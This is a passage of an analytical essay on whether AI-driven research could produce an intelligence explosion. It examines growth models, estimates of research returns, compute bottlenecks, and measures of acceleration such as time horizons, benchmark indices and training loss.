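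Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that machines will ever outperform people at virtually everything, because systems built so differently from us will probably keep some weaknesses. Such weaknesses would make superintelligence in Bostrom's sense less likely, but they don't rule out a runaway improvement in AI research, since a machine could transform that research long before it scores 100% on a test of human abilities. They draw on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that people could be caught off guard if they expect AI to become just like a human before it surpasses us.

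### Evidence for a common factor

Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that the problem would be less serious if a real, measurable general ability lay behind performance in many areas. Researchers have looked for one by applying factor analysis to the scores of AI models, and most have found that a single factor explains most of the differences between them:

- *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 79.4% of the variation in benchmark scores among leading models.
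- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the figure at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.
- *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% that psychologists typically attribute to *g* in people.

There are exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also found a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early analysis of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues. That analysis found several factors, and the largest explained only a third of the variation that the tests shared.

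This is good evidence that the models' scores rise and fall together. It weakens the claim that any ranking of today's models must be arbitrary, because when almost all the scores agree, most reasonable weightings will produce a similar order. But a common factor need not be a single ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Computing power may similarly explain why AI models' scores are correlated. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that found a close link between models' capabilities and the computing power used to train them.

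The choice of tests also matters. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* warns that many popular benchmarks may measure much the same thing, and proposes more basic cognitive tests. Factor analysis also can't detect a weakness that all the models share. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If every model in a sample did, their storage scores wouldn't differ, and the analysis could find one dominant factor even though every model lacked an ability that people rely on constantly.

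Even a perfect common factor would not provide the scale that exponential growth requires. Factor analysis can rank models, but its zero point and unit size are conventions, so a factor score of 2 doesn't mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 1. *One Capability or Many?* found that the single factor became even more dominant when it used only the models' rank order on each benchmark. That makes the ranking more trustworthy, but using only rank order discards the distances between models.

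## Growth models that replace intelligence with research labour

Several recent models of the intelligence explosion don't need a scale of intelligence. They start from the assumption that AI can already do AI research as well as a person, then estimate how many such researchers a given stock of computers can run. A count of researchers has a natural zero and unit, so "doubling" and "exponential" have clear meanings. But the conclusions are about how much research machines do, which could grow enormously even if each machine reasons no better than before.

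### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the underlying model in 1995 to explain long-run growth in technology. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord writes its central equation as

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

The symbols mean the following:

- A is the level of technology. In the AI versions it is computational efficiency, the amount of research that one unit of computing power can do.
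- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.4 times as fast.
- β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find, as Thorstad argues they do. If β is 0.5 and labour stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls by 29% each time A doubles.

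With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth keeps slowing down. AI changes this because better efficiency also supplies more labour. If C is the computing power devoted to AI research, then L = C × A, and substituting this gives

dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays fixed, growth accelerates to infinity when the power 1 + λ − β is above 1, that is, when λ is larger than β. This means the extra labour from each gain in efficiency outweighs the extra difficulty of finding the next one. The condition plays the same role here as the proportionality thesis does in Chalmers's argument.

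For example, suppose the constant δC^λ is 1 and A starts at 1. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the power is 1.2 and the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5. Swapping the values of λ and β gives a power of 0.8 and the solution A = (1 + 0.2t)^5.

| Year | Efficiency if the power is 0.8 | Efficiency if the power is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 3,125 |
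| 5 | 32 | Infinite |

After one year the two cases are still close, so rough measurements of early progress could easily fail to distinguish them. Even in the slower case, the same computers do the work of 32 times as many researchers by year 5.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this the conventional model. In this model, "intelligence" more precisely means algorithm quality. The paper's title gives one objection, that many researchers working in parallel may not speed up progress as much as the model assumes.

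### Eth and Davidson's software intelligence explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson apply this reasoning in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume AI can substitute for any remote research worker at the leading AI companies, and hold hardware fixed. They define a software intelligence explosion as a period of rapid, accelerating progress from software alone that results in significantly superhuman AI.

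A toy model illustrates the mechanism. It starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the infinite series of doublings finishes in 8 months. Each doubling in this model reduces the compute needed to run a researcher but doesn't improve the papers that researcher writes.

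Outside the toy model, the outcome depends on the returns to research, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's equation, r is λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. If r is 0.7, efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in under a year before it slows much. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and efficiency in the equation reaches infinity in under three months.

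To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the effort that went into it. Eth and Davidson collect figures for several fields, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds a later one for language models:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
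| Learning games from less data | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Most of the estimates are above 1, but they are very uncertain. The estimates for image recognition range from 0.8 to 2.4, which is consistent with both a fizzle and an explosion. The estimate for algorithms in general comes from comparing a 28% yearly gain in efficiency with roughly 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, and Eth and Davidson advise readers to be especially skeptical of it.

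Their overall guess is that r is between 1 and 4, but they reduce this to between 0.5 and 2 because past software improvements came while researchers' computing power was growing every year, and a software explosion would have to happen without that growth. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely", though nobody can be confident either way. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion, because the range includes 1.

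### Where intelligence comes back in

The guess of 1 to 4 includes an upward adjustment, perhaps by as much as a factor of two, for improvements in what AI can do. Eth and Davidson count such an improvement as one doubling of software if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This works for a model that writes the same kind of code with fewer mistakes, but it is much less clear how to count a model that can prove a theorem its predecessor could never prove, because no number of copies of the predecessor may be equivalent to it. Counting new abilities therefore raises the problem of measuring intelligence again, and Eth and Davidson think these abilities have done more than efficiency to make AI useful.

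Meeting the "significantly superhuman" part of their definition also takes more than efficiency. They argue that cheaper training lets a company train a larger system, and that larger systems tend to have new abilities. This link is reasonable, and the history of language models supports it, but it is a separate premise that a value of r above 1 for efficiency doesn't establish.

The forecast also depends on how much computing an AI needs to match a person. The first AI to do so might have to think for thousands of seconds to produce what an expert does in one. In that case, as Eth and Davidson point out, ten million AI systems would do the work of only a few thousand experts. In the worked example with a power of 1.2, needing a thousand times as much computing per researcher would divide the growth constant by 1,000^0.6, or about 63, and move the infinity from year 5 to year 315. Human researchers,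 whom the example leaves out, would shorten that wait by making AI more efficient in the meantime. Even so, two forecasters who both expect "AI that does research as well as a person" next year could be predicting very different futures if only one of them includes the computing required in that definition.

### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

AI could speed up its own progress by improving software, improving chip technology or producing more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of these feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The two chip loops are more likely to keep going, but they involve factories, so they would probably take longer to start.

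Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the connections between such loops. Progress in one research sector helps the others, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if together these effects outweigh diminishing returns. They also run a simple simulation with numbers chosen to match recent AI progress. In it, a singularity arrives within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result as long as the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

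This makes an explosion easier to reach than in a model of software alone, because no single feedback loop has to be strong enough to cause one by itself. It also moves the conclusion further from Good's, because the economy could grow very fast without any machine becoming smarter than today's best researchers.

### A labour explosion and what it sets a limit on

Ord argues that when A stands for efficiency, this whole family of models describes an efficiency explosion, or "more precisely, a labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion.

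He still thinks such a model is useful as a rough lower bound on growth. At every stage, AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent instead of cheaper, and the best strategy presumably includes some of both. If efficiency gains alone would produce explosive growth, having the option to make AI more intelligent shouldn't slow it.

The argument is sound within its scope, but it sets a minimum on how fast research capacity could grow, not on how intelligent machines would become. It also depends on the model's other assumptions. If a shortage of experiments holds research back, progress could fall below the supposed minimum.

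Good's argument doesn't show that a machine that outperforms any one person would also outperform a research community. A labour explosion avoids this gap by relying on many copies of a machine. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the computers needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. If each copy matched a good researcher, together they would supply more research labour than the people who built the model.

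### Whether numbers can replace ability

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, which Tadepalli finds implausible. For example, the equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's alternative divides AI research into tasks and tracks two quantities. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power is spread over more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows.

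How severely the human tasks limit progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, unlimited AI labour multiplies research by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

With no substitution (σ = 0), the limits are 2 when half the tasks are automated and 10 when 90% are, the same as for instant thinking. With σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limits are about 6 and 370. A claim that AI has automated 90% of AI research is therefore little help in estimating how much faster research can go, unless we also have a view about the other 10%.

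Tadepalli uses data on recent progress to estimate returns of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. An explosion requires both to exceed 1, which happens in 49% of simulations that vary the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are rough and come from past AI development. The more reliable result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because its return is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

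If a new model writes better code at the same cost, Eth and Davidson call it a gain in capability, while Tadepalli calls it a gain in efficiency because the model still does the same task. Tadepalli therefore also treats quantity as a substitute for quality within a task. This is more plausible for debugging a program than for AI research as a whole, but the objection about first-year students still applies to a task such as "choose a research direction".

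### The time per cycle

The growth equation also assumes that each gain feeds back immediately. In practice, AI has to design, train and test a successor before that successor can do any research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

If improvements arrive only once a year in the earlier example with a power of 1.2, efficiency goes from 1 to 2, 4.3, 10, 26 and then 76 at year 5, when the continuous equation gives infinity. Efficiency will eventually outgrow any exponential, but it never becomes infinite, because there are a finite number of yearly steps before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

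To reach infinity by some date, AI would have to complete infinitely many cycles before then, so the cycles must shrink fast enough for their total length to be finite. Cycles of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to 2 years, which is why the speed explosion has an end date. Cycles of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but the first hundred take 5.2 years, the first million take 14.4 years, and the total has no limit. Adding the same small amount each cycle is enough to reach infinity on the first schedule, while no finite improvement per cycle is enough to reach it by any date on the second.

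Ord's examples of actual generation times range from seconds, for an agent that rewrites the software around itself, to months for a better training method and decades for a new way of printing chips. The shortest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

Eth and Davidson accept that training time is an obstacle, but they expect it to delay an explosion, not prevent it. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, a company could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. Ord doubts that anyone can repeat this indefinitely, and thinks it more plausible that cycles will shorten for a while and then reach a minimum. Progress would accelerate while cycles were shortening, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they reached the minimum,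 and finally level off.

Ord's result also limits what we can learn from a short record of growth. Growth that rises from 10% to 20% to 30% a month, and keeps gaining ten points a month, would never reach infinity, even though its first months look like the start of growth that does. A measured r above 1 is some evidence that an explosion is coming, but it doesn't settle what happens once the cycles stop shrinking.

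Slower growth isn't necessarily safe, and Ord cautions that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous. A company three months behind the leader would be as far behind as one that trails by two and a half years today, and each new model could be a much larger jump from the last. AI development might also speed up more than safety research or society's ability to respond.

### What counts as a research input

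In the models discussed so far, labour is the only input that grows. AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and in a software explosion the amount of computing power stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether extra labour could make up for this limit.

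Whitfill and Wu's answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing. If it is above 1, enough labour can replace computing, and an explosion requires only that λ exceed β, as before. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of computing eventually limits research, however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find, in which case human researchers could cause one by themselves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

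They tried two definitions of the second input and got opposite results. The last column assumes that labour and the other input start out equally important, and treats the second estimate as zero:

| Second input | Estimated elasticity | Effect of 1,000 times as much labour |
|---|---|---|
| Raw computing power | 2.58 | About 330 times as much research |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 (statistically no different from 0) | No extra research |

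Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies responded by using far more of it per employee, which looks like replacing labour with computing. But the largest models also grew, so the price of an experiment close to their size rose faster than wages. Whether the input other than labour became cheaper or more expensive depends on whether a researcher needs computing itself or experiments close to the size of the largest models.

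Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they accept that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is less stable than they suggest. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when they calculated the price of computing differently, though the margin of error includes 1.

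In reply to the worry about experiments, Eth and Davidson argue that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a system the size of GPT-3, every researcher could run experiments of that size. This is true for experiments of a fixed size, but it doesn't help with experiments near the frontier, because better software also moves the frontier by raising what the largest training run can achieve.

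The disagreement is therefore about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, which is good evidence that they can learn a lot. It is weaker evidence about untried ideas that may work only at large scale. Whitfill and Wu's second model allows for extrapolating from small experiments but assumes that AI researchers are no better at it than people. If AI researchers kept getting better at it, a fixed supply of computing would yield more and more useful experiments.

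### Testing the opening assumption

The simplest of these models begin with AI that can do AI research as well as a person can. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives unusually detailed evidence of how close the company is to having such AI. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

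The rate varied widely by type of work. OpenAI highlights three of the figures below. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports those for technical questions and training environments. Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks, so they may overlap.

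| Type of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. People also tend to delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, so the rates for all research tasks are probably lower. The unevenness across tasks matters as much as the average, because a team can't make up for poor serving code by monitoring its training runs exceptionally well.

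The report also shows how hard L is to measure. By October, OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. If an agent's workday counted as a person's, the company's research labour would have grown almost sevenfold. But when OpenAI asked staff how much of their team they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40%. If output is proportional to headcount, one person with agents does as much as about 1.7 people without them. When asked separately about computing power, staff would give up only 30%, so they seem to find losing computing power slightly harder than losing colleagues.

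Which person the AI has to match also matters here. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes another survey, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. So AI is already more useful than a capable human as an assistant, but it doesn't yet match the people who decide what to work on. Researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, those working on the first stage of training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

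Researchers call the missing skill research taste, and the growth equation has no term for it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists research taste and vision among the things economists have yet to model. OpenAI's earlier report, from September, found that agents rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and one of its researchers had no confidence that people would stay ahead on ideas for much longer.

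## Benchmarks, time horizons and training loss as measures of acceleration

If AI is already speeding up its own development, models should be improving faster than they used to. In 2026 several organisations reported that they are. But one measured the length of the tasks a model can complete, another its performance across many tests, and another how well it predicts text. Any of these can start improving faster while the others don't, and none of them is the same as intelligence in Good's or Chalmers's sense.

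### Time horizons

The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times people on a set of software tasks, records how often a model completes each task, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people take. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. A model with a three-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person three hours, however long the model itself needs.

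Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these horizons:

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

According to Marcus in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a later model, Claude Mythos, reached a time horizon of about 16 hours. METR first estimated that horizons double every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that for more recent models they double about every three and a half months, or grow about tenfold a year.

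The newest time-horizon estimates are very rough. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving little evidence of where its ability ends. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artefact.

The success rate used to define a time horizon also affects how much of an advance a model appears to be. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at a 50% success rate, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. At 80%, its horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

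Critics also doubt that the tasks represent real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a program scores every task, that few tasks have penalties for mistakes, and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR's *Notes* (2026) reports a similar problem with another coding benchmark, where the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the benchmark's tests.

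These objections cast more doubt on the measured time horizons than on their trend. If the horizon for real work were always a tenth of the measured one, it would double just as often. The trend would overstate progress on real work only if AI improved more slowly at messy work than at tidy tasks. That is quite possible, since developers can train a model much more easily on tasks that a program can score.

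### What an infinite horizon would mean

Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a time horizon is somewhat like an engineer's mean time between failures, which goes to infinity when a machine merely stops failing. Suppose that a task consists of one-minute steps and that one mistake ruins it. The horizon is the length at which a model's chance of a perfect run falls to half:

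| Success rate on each step | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 minutes |
| 99.9% | 11.5 hours |
| 99.99% | 116 hours |
| 100% | Infinite |

Each gain of less than one percentage point multiplies the horizon by ten or more, much as Hutter's rescaling turned tiny improvements in chess into enormous ones.

Real models don't have a constant error rate. If they did, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, which for Opus 4.5 would be 93 minutes. Its actual 80% horizon is 27 minutes, so it evidently failed at many fairly short tasks too, and the number of steps can't be the only thing that makes a task hard for it.

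Ord's conclusion doesn't depend on these details, though. A system with an infinite time horizon could reliably do the kinds of tasks in METR's set, however long they were. But it might still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas, which the tasks don't test. Another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing power. Ord also doubts that growing horizons would make cycles of self-improvement much shorter, because a horizon measures the length of tasks rather than how fast a system does them.

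### Which claims survive a change of scale

Chess progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another, but Ord argues that measuring AI progress isn't hopeless, because some claims hold on many scales. He calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without limit, the other does too. A quantity and its square root are similar in this sense, so if one goes to infinity by a certain date, the other does too.

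A narrow measure of AI progress may rise without a matching rise in a broad one. One of Ord's examples is effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a program can check. Current methods might not produce a system that is good at work that a program can't check, so effective compute could go to infinity while the system remained worse than people at some kinds of thinking.

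Ord compares this to the physics of black holes. The first mathematical description of a black hole contained infinities at the edge and at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the one at the edge was only an artefact of the coordinates, whereas the one at the centre remained when they changed coordinates.

Ord's reply is correct, but it helps little with the evidence from 2026. Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to reach infinity, and a short record of growth can't show whether a curve is heading there. People usually claim only that progress has sped up, and a change of scale can make a gradual speed-up disappear.

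A sudden speed-up is harder to remove. Let x be one measure of AI and let y = g(x) be a rescaled version, where g is smooth and always increasing. Then

dy/dt = g′(x) × dx/dt.

If x suddenly starts to rise twice as fast, y does too, whatever g is. A sharp bend in a trend is therefore better evidence of acceleration than a gentle curve, provided the test didn't change at the same time.

### Epoch AI's search for a bend

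Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score.
- The second measure is the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so a straight line means a constant doubling time.
- A mathematics index combines several tests, from school competition problems to the very hard FrontierMath.
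- An index based on WeirdML V2 measures how well models do when they have only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted them to the early results, checked their forecasts for the next six months, then added another result and repeated both steps.

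For the first three measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line from 2023 onwards predicted these measures poorly. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

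Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained their models for conditions as restrictive as WeirdML's. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration harder to detect. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch therefore warns that the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work.

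This is strong evidence that something changed in 2024, but we can learn little from it about an intelligence explosion. Two straight lines describe a single change of pace, after which progress is steady again, whereas in an explosion the pace would keep rising. Several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch couldn't determine how fast progress was growing.

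### The missing vertical axis

A broader objection is that AI capability has no scale on which each unit stands for the same amount of capability. Temperature has such a scale, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30, but exam marks generally don't. A student who gets six questions right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but few people would say 50% better.

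Combining many tests doesn't solve the problem. For its mathematics index, Epoch assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 50% of the time. One more unit of ability takes it to 73%, and another to 88%. These two gains count as equal only because the formula makes them equal. Another S-shaped curve might fit the same answers about as well and space the models differently.

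Time horizons have a natural zero and a natural unit, but they give strange results as a measure of capability. Opus 4.6's horizon was about seven hours longer than Opus 4.5's. Measured in hours, that update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. The time people need for a task may rise exponentially with its difficulty, and if so, a horizon that keeps doubling could reflect steady progress through increasingly difficult tasks.

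The two measures give very different impressions of the same period. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the longest horizon in Lee's list rose from 3 hours to 12, while the best score on the Epoch AI index rose from 150 for GPT-5 to about 156 for GPT-5.3 Codex. The fourfold rise in the horizon can't be compared with the 4% rise in the index, because the index has an arbitrary zero, which makes percentage changes in it meaningless.

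The objection could also explain the 2024 bend. Suppose ability rises steadily, but newer tests are more sensitive than older ones to small differences between models. A trend measured on a scale that combines the two will then bend upwards where they join. Many new tests of coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, and METR's task set also joins very short tasks to much longer ones. The bends in the ECI and the time horizon might therefore come from the same measurement fault, in which case they wouldn't confirm each other. The measure that didn't bend, WeirdML, is a single benchmark with no such join.

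This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Epoch's account of WeirdML fits the same facts. Testing models from before and after 2024 on the same tasks, ranging widely in difficulty, would help decide between them.

The objection is convincing against precise claims, such as the claim that AI is twice as capable as it was a year ago, but some comparisons of size are still meaningful. People must have some rough sense of how large advances in AI have been, or they couldn't reject the idea that Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined.

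One practical response is to measure something that matters in itself, such as revenue, which has a true zero and equal units. But revenue can mislead about acceleration in another way. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, without Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 that he covers. Yet OpenAI's revenue had been growing at a fairly steady three to four times a year and Anthropic's at about ten. The total accelerated largely because Anthropic, which was growing faster, made up a growing share of it. An average over many AI abilities could accelerate in the same way, even if no single ability improved faster than before.

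### OpenAI's record of training loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure that doesn't rely on a collection of tests. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a stage they call pretraining. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is

loss = −average of ln(p),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss of successive models on the company's own code, which it had kept out of their training. The third column below converts the loss back into a typical probability, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms:

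| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that companies should use loss to compare models and agree on limits, mainly because new abilities have appeared as loss has fallen, regardless of which tests were popular at the time. But he accepts that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. The record therefore supports a forecast that new abilities will appear at a loss near 0.7, but not a forecast of which ones.

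Loss began falling much faster in 2026, and the bend is too sharp for a smooth change of scale to remove. The contrast is larger because loss had been unusually flat before then. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which is nearly three years older. The post also reports Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which could affect comparisons with the oldest models but wouldn't explain a bend in 2026.

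The flat period also shows that large gains in capability may not appear in loss. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, while loss hardly changed. Most of the progress came from training after pretraining, especially the training that produced reasoning models. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss. Test results began to improve faster in 2024 and loss in 2026, so a forecaster could date the acceleration of AI to either year.

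Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either, because some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 12.5% of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss is 0.2, but 44% if it is 0.6. OpenAI expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach that minimum. If so, equal reductions in loss do not represent equal gains in intelligence.

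This record supports a claim about general intelligence only if better prediction of OpenAI's code brings better thinking about most other things. The history of language models supports a loose link of this kind. Google DeepMind researchers note that a low perplexity score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Microsoft has since reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's data and the same tokens, which is close to the loss of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. If loss largely determines ability, the two models should be about equally capable after similar further training, which researchers could check.

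OpenAI attributes the steeper fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Pachocki thinks a flood of AI-driven advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. That would be large-scale recursive self-improvement, but the acceleration of 2026 is only weak evidence for it.

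### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Evidence from Anthropic suggests a much larger role for AI. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

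Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers this number very uncertain. If the contributions are additive, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old pace without using AI.

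The estimated speed-up depends partly on which models are included. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model gave a far higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, since people answered quickly and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Both figures could be right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the company would work about twice as fast.

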